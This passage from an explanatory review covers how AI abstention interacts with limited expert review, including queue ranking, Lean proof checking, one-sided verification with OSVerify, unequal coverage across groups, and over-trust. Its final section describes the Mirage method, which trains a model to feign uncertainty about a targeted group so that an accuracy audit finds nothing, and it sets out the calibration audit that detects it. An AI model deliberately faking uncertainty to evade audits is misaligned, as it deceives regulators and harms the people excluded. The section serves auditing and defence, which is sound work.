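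The order of the queue matters too. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank answers by

$$\frac{r \times c \times h}{q},$$

where $r$ is the estimated risk that the answer is wrong, $c$ is how easily a reviewer could fix it, $h$ is the harm it would do and $q$ is the cost of reviewing it. If harm and cost are equal, an answer with a 60% risk and a fixability of 0.8 scores 0.48, while one with a 90% risk and a fixability of 0.1 scores 0.09.

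Park and colleagues tested this on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, with capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by the full formula both filled the queue almost entirely with wrong answers. But the available evidence was enough to fix only about 43 of the wrong answers in the risk-only queue, compared with 102 in the formula's queue. The formula left more of the serious errors unreviewed, including every answer that distorted the scope of a claim. The researchers also assigned the fixability scores themselves, by type of error, so the test doesn't show how well anyone could estimate them in practice. The formula also puts the problems that experts are least likely to settle at the bottom of the queue, which is awkward for an overseer of hard problems.

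*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out that the penalty for abstaining also changes with the length of the queue. If a backlog raises the penalty in Chow's rule from 0.1 to 0.3, the threshold for answering falls from 90% to 70%, so people who ask on a busy day get riskier answers.

Experts may also have little interest in reading AI-written work, even when they have the time. OpenAI released a large batch of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026. About a month later, Karagila (2026) reported in *Disarming the AI Bomb* that most of the mathematicians he had talked to were in no particular rush to read them.

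### Which hard problems to label next

A developer who wants to improve the model should label problems that distinguish between the rules it might have learned. In the addition example, one five-digit sum with its correct answer eliminates the rule that keeps only the last four digits, which 100 million shorter sums could not do. Another 99 five-digit sums would add little, so it makes sense to sort the flagged problems by type and have an expert label a few of each.

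A developer who wants to know the error rate among the unflagged answers needs a random sample of those answers, because reviewing flagged problems provides no evidence about them. Suppose the expert spends 60 of the 200 hours on 30 unflagged answers and settles 18. The expected number of errors is 2.6 if the selective risk is 14% and 5.3 if it is 29%, so the sample could easily fail to distinguish the two detectors. The expert could have used those 60 hours to make about 13 corrections in the flagged queue. The estimate would also cover only the kinds of problem the expert can settle.

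If several experts are available at different prices, the developer also has to learn which to ask. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reports that a system can learn this with substantially fewer paid expert answers than usual.

### Checking the answer with a proof checker

For some problems, the overseer can check the answer directly. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every logical step of a proof written in a formal language. The result does not depend on whether the problem resembles the training data or on how confident the model is.

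Suppose the model can write formal proofs for half of the answers it gets right. Lean then certifies 300 answers, including 60 that the detector had wrongly flagged. Among the unflagged answers, 240 have proofs and 320 do not. All 80 errors are among those 320, so their error rate is 25%, compared with 14% for all unflagged answers. The overseer can therefore rely on the certified answers and should be more suspicious of the unflagged answers without proofs.

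A proof checker can verify answers even to questions that nobody has solved. The research group Epoch AI has a benchmark of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, in which a model must supply a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation.

The main risk is that the formal statement does not match the problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains that Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. If someone wrote the fraction puzzle, $\frac{a}{b+c} + \frac{b}{a+c} + \frac{c}{a+b} = 4$, using Lean's division of natural numbers, which rounds down, Lean would accept $a = 8$, $b = 1$, $c = 1$, because 8/2 is 4 and each 1/9 rounds down to 0. The real sum is about 4.22.

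*Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark of open problems written in Lean, lists other mistakes of this kind. Some arise because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and subtracting a larger one from a smaller one gives 0. People also leave out conditions in translation or repeat errors from the original source.

Asking an AI system to check the statement may not be enough. *AI4SLT* (2026), a paper on a Lean library for learning theory, reports that three wrong statements survived several rounds of AI self-checking until a person found counterexamples. In each case the AI had kept leaving a gap in the proof, which was a useful warning. It recommends that a person review every statement before anyone tries to prove it. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, since a one-line statement can have a hundred-page proof.

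The other limit is how little formal proof covers. According to a research paper quoted in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026), only a tiny proportion of the mathematical research literature exists in Lean, which restricts the results a model can build on. Most questions outside mathematics, such as which disease a patient has, have no formal proof.

### One-sided verification

When there is no formal proof, an overseer can have another model look for errors. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies this for research problems where AI systems produce many proposed solutions, few of them valid. Its filter discards suspect solutions and experts review the rest, so a missed error only wastes an expert's time, but a false rejection may lose a discovery. In the 1,000-problem example, by contrast, experts review the flagged problems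 and users receive the remaining answers unchecked.

The filter should therefore reject as many invalid solutions as possible while rejecting at most a small share of the valid ones, such as 5%. If a share $p$ of all solutions are valid, and the filter rejects a share $s$ of the invalid solutions and $f$ of the valid ones, the number of reviews for each valid solution found is

$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-s)}{p(1-f)}.$$

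If 5% of the solutions are valid, experts without a filter have to review 20 on average to find a valid one. A filter that rejects 58% of the invalid solutions and 5% of the valid ones reduces this to 9.4.

The usual approach is to ask a model many times whether the whole solution is correct and to reject it if enough of the verdicts are negative. Nie and colleagues expected that it would be easier to judge one specific alleged error than a whole solution. Their method, OSVerify, has three steps:

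1. Split the solution into halves and then quarters, and have a model look for errors in the whole solution and in each part, with the full text available.
2. Ask a model 16 times whether each alleged error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution.
3. Score the solution by the largest share of "serious" verdicts for any one alleged error, and reject it if the score reaches a threshold.

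They tested this on solutions to problems from the Putnam, an American university competition, on a set of competition solutions called Hard2Verify, and on solutions to the First Proof research problems. They deliberately used weak models as checkers, to imitate problems beyond the checker's own ability. With gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and at most 5% of valid solutions rejected, the filters rejected these shares of the invalid ones:

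| Method | Putnam | Hard2Verify | First Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 verdicts on the whole solution | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with extra training for step 2 | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

On average, experts would have to review 46% fewer invalid solutions with OSVerify, and 57% fewer with the extra training.

Passing the filter is still weak evidence that a solution is valid. The First Proof set had 59 invalid solutions and 35 valid ones. Even the best version of the filter passed about 22 invalid solutions along with 34 valid ones, so about 40% of the solutions the experts received were invalid.

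These results are also slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the test solutions. In a fairer test, they set the threshold using 100 valid solutions to other Putnam problems. OSVerify then rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones, while the whole-solution method rejected nothing. A developer can set such a threshold without any invalid examples, but still needs valid solutions to similar problems. For problems that nobody has solved, the developer would have to use a threshold set on easier problems, with no guarantee that it will reject only 5% of valid solutions.

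The researchers also used OSVerify with stronger models to review 11 OpenAI preprints, each on a central problem in its area of mathematics. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, and experts confirmed them, although the main conclusions held after revision. Combined with an AI problem solver, it helped prove three open conjectures in the Langlands program, which connects number theory with other areas of mathematics. Pointing to an alleged error at a specific step helps an expert more than a flag alone, because the expert can check that step first.

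### Abstentions that fall unevenly

The average selective risk can hide large differences between topics. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 problems are algebra and 200 are geometry, and that the detector catches 80% of errors and falsely flags 20% of correct answers in both:

| | Algebra | Geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 800 | 200 |
| Answers the model would get wrong | 240 | 160 |
| Flagged | 304 (38%) | 136 (68%) |
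| Answered | 496 | 64 |
| Errors among the answers | 48 (10%) | 32 (50%) |

The overall selective risk is still 14%, but half of the geometry answers are wrong. People who ask about geometry get fewer answers, and those answers are much less reliable.

Abstaining can also affect some groups of people differently from others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a process in which some people get AI-assisted decisions and others, often from groups with little training data, get decisions made by humans alone. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a 2021 study by Jones and colleagues, which found that abstaining can improve average accuracy while widening the gap between groups.

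But making the model answer equally often for every group could be worse. To match its 62% coverage in algebra, the model would have to answer 124 geometry problems. It can get only 40 right, so at least 84 of them would be wrong. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) also cites a proof that a classifier cannot always meet some fairness standards if it has to decide every case. Limiting the error rate separately for each group would protect people who ask about geometry from bad answers, but Salem and colleagues note that groups with higher error rates will then get fewer answers.

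Whether this harms those groups depends on what happens to the flagged cases. A patient whose case goes promptly to a good specialist may be better off than one who gets the model's answer, but a patient who waits for months is probably not. An overseer should therefore track coverage, selective risk and waiting time for each group.

*The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) adds a useful check for methods said to even out coverage, which is to compare them with adding random noise to the confidence score. Noise also makes coverage more equal, but only by making the score less informative, so a method is worth using only if it does better than noise.

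### Trusting the unflagged answers too much

Flags can make people less careful with unflagged answers. Suppose that without flags, an overseer who knows 40% of the answers are wrong reads them all sceptically and misses 200 of the 400 errors. If the overseer instead trusts every unflagged answer, 80 errors go unnoticed with the better detector and 200 with the weaker one, so the weaker detector doesn't reduce the number of unnoticed errors.

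Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how abstention affects trust. In their preregistered experiment, 455 people made eight financial decisions with AI advice. One group received advice every time. The other group received no advice on two of the decisions, and was told that the AI gave advice when it judged this to be beneficial. The researchers chose those two decisions at random, so the abstentions carried no information about the quality of the other advice.

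On the last two decisions, where both groups received advice, people who considered themselves financially expert switched to the AI's recommendation 53% of the time if they had seen it abstain and 38% if they had not. Among the others, the rate was 68% with abstention and 73% without, a difference that could be due to chance. So even an uninformative abstention can make people who consider themselves expert more willing to follow an AI.

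The self-rated experts were not necessarily wrong to accept advice more often when the AI sometimes abstained. All the advice in the experiment was sound, and an exploratory analysis suggested that abstention made their final decisions more accurate. They didn't report more confidence in the AI. Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice wore the experts out and that the breaks kept them willing to listen. But because the AI never gave bad advice, the experiment didn't test whether abstention would also have made them accept bad advice more often.

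People also seem to have trouble rejecting bad suggestions. When Xu and colleagues showed people the model's two most likely answers, people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right, but by only 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. A simple precaution for flagged problems is to hide the model's answer. In a 2022 experiment by Bondi and colleagues, described by Ruggieri and Pugnana, people did better when they knew the model had deferred to them but did not see its prediction. For unflagged answers, an overseer can mix in some known errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

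### Abstaining on purpose

An institution can also use abstention to hide its motives. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Openly rejecting them could attract a regulator's attention, so the lender says its model is uncertain about them and sends them through a slow, demanding review that many will abandon.

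The researchers showed that this is easy to do with a training method they call Mirage. For the targeted people, the model learns to give the correct one of $C$ possible answers a probability of only

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}$$

and to divide the rest equally among the other answers. With two possible answers and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the model gives the correct answer 60% and the wrong one 40%. It still picks the right answer, but a rule that abstains below 70% confidence would exclude the whole group.

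In one test, the manipulation targeted people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a loan for home improvements. The model's accuracy for this group was 93.6% before the manipulation and 93.7% after, so an accuracy audit would have found nothing wrong.

A calibration audit can find the manipulation, because the model is right about the targeted people much more often than its 60% confidence implies. In the loan data, the gap between confidence and accuracy at the targeted confidence level was 11 percentage points. The gap would have been larger if some applicants at that level had not really been hard to predict.

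The lender may not want to reveal its model, and an auditor cannot simply trust the confidence levels that the lender reports. The proposed audit uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a claim about secret data without revealing the data:

1. The lender commits to a model, so that it cannot swap in another one during the audit.
2. The auditor supplies reference cases with known outcomes, and the lender proves that its confidence levels for them came from the committed model.
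3. The lender groups the cases by confidence and proves that the gap between confidence and accuracy in every group is below a public limit.

This took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model, or about seven minutes for 1,000 cases. It took 333 seconds per case for a larger model that estimates age from photographs, or almost four days for 1,000.

Models can be badly calibrated by accident, so a failed audit doesn't prove dishonesty, and Rabanser and colleagues treat it as a reason to investigate. A dishonest institution can also pass the audit if the reference cases include too few people from the group it targets. Detection got worse as the researchers removed cases from that group. The auditor therefore has to guess which groups an institution might target, or collect enough cases to cover them all.

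The audit also requires knowing the correct answers. An auditor can find out whether past borrowers repaid their loans, but cannot measure calibration on hard problems that nobody can solve. If a developer's model abstains on those problems, the auditor cannot tell whether it is really uncertain.
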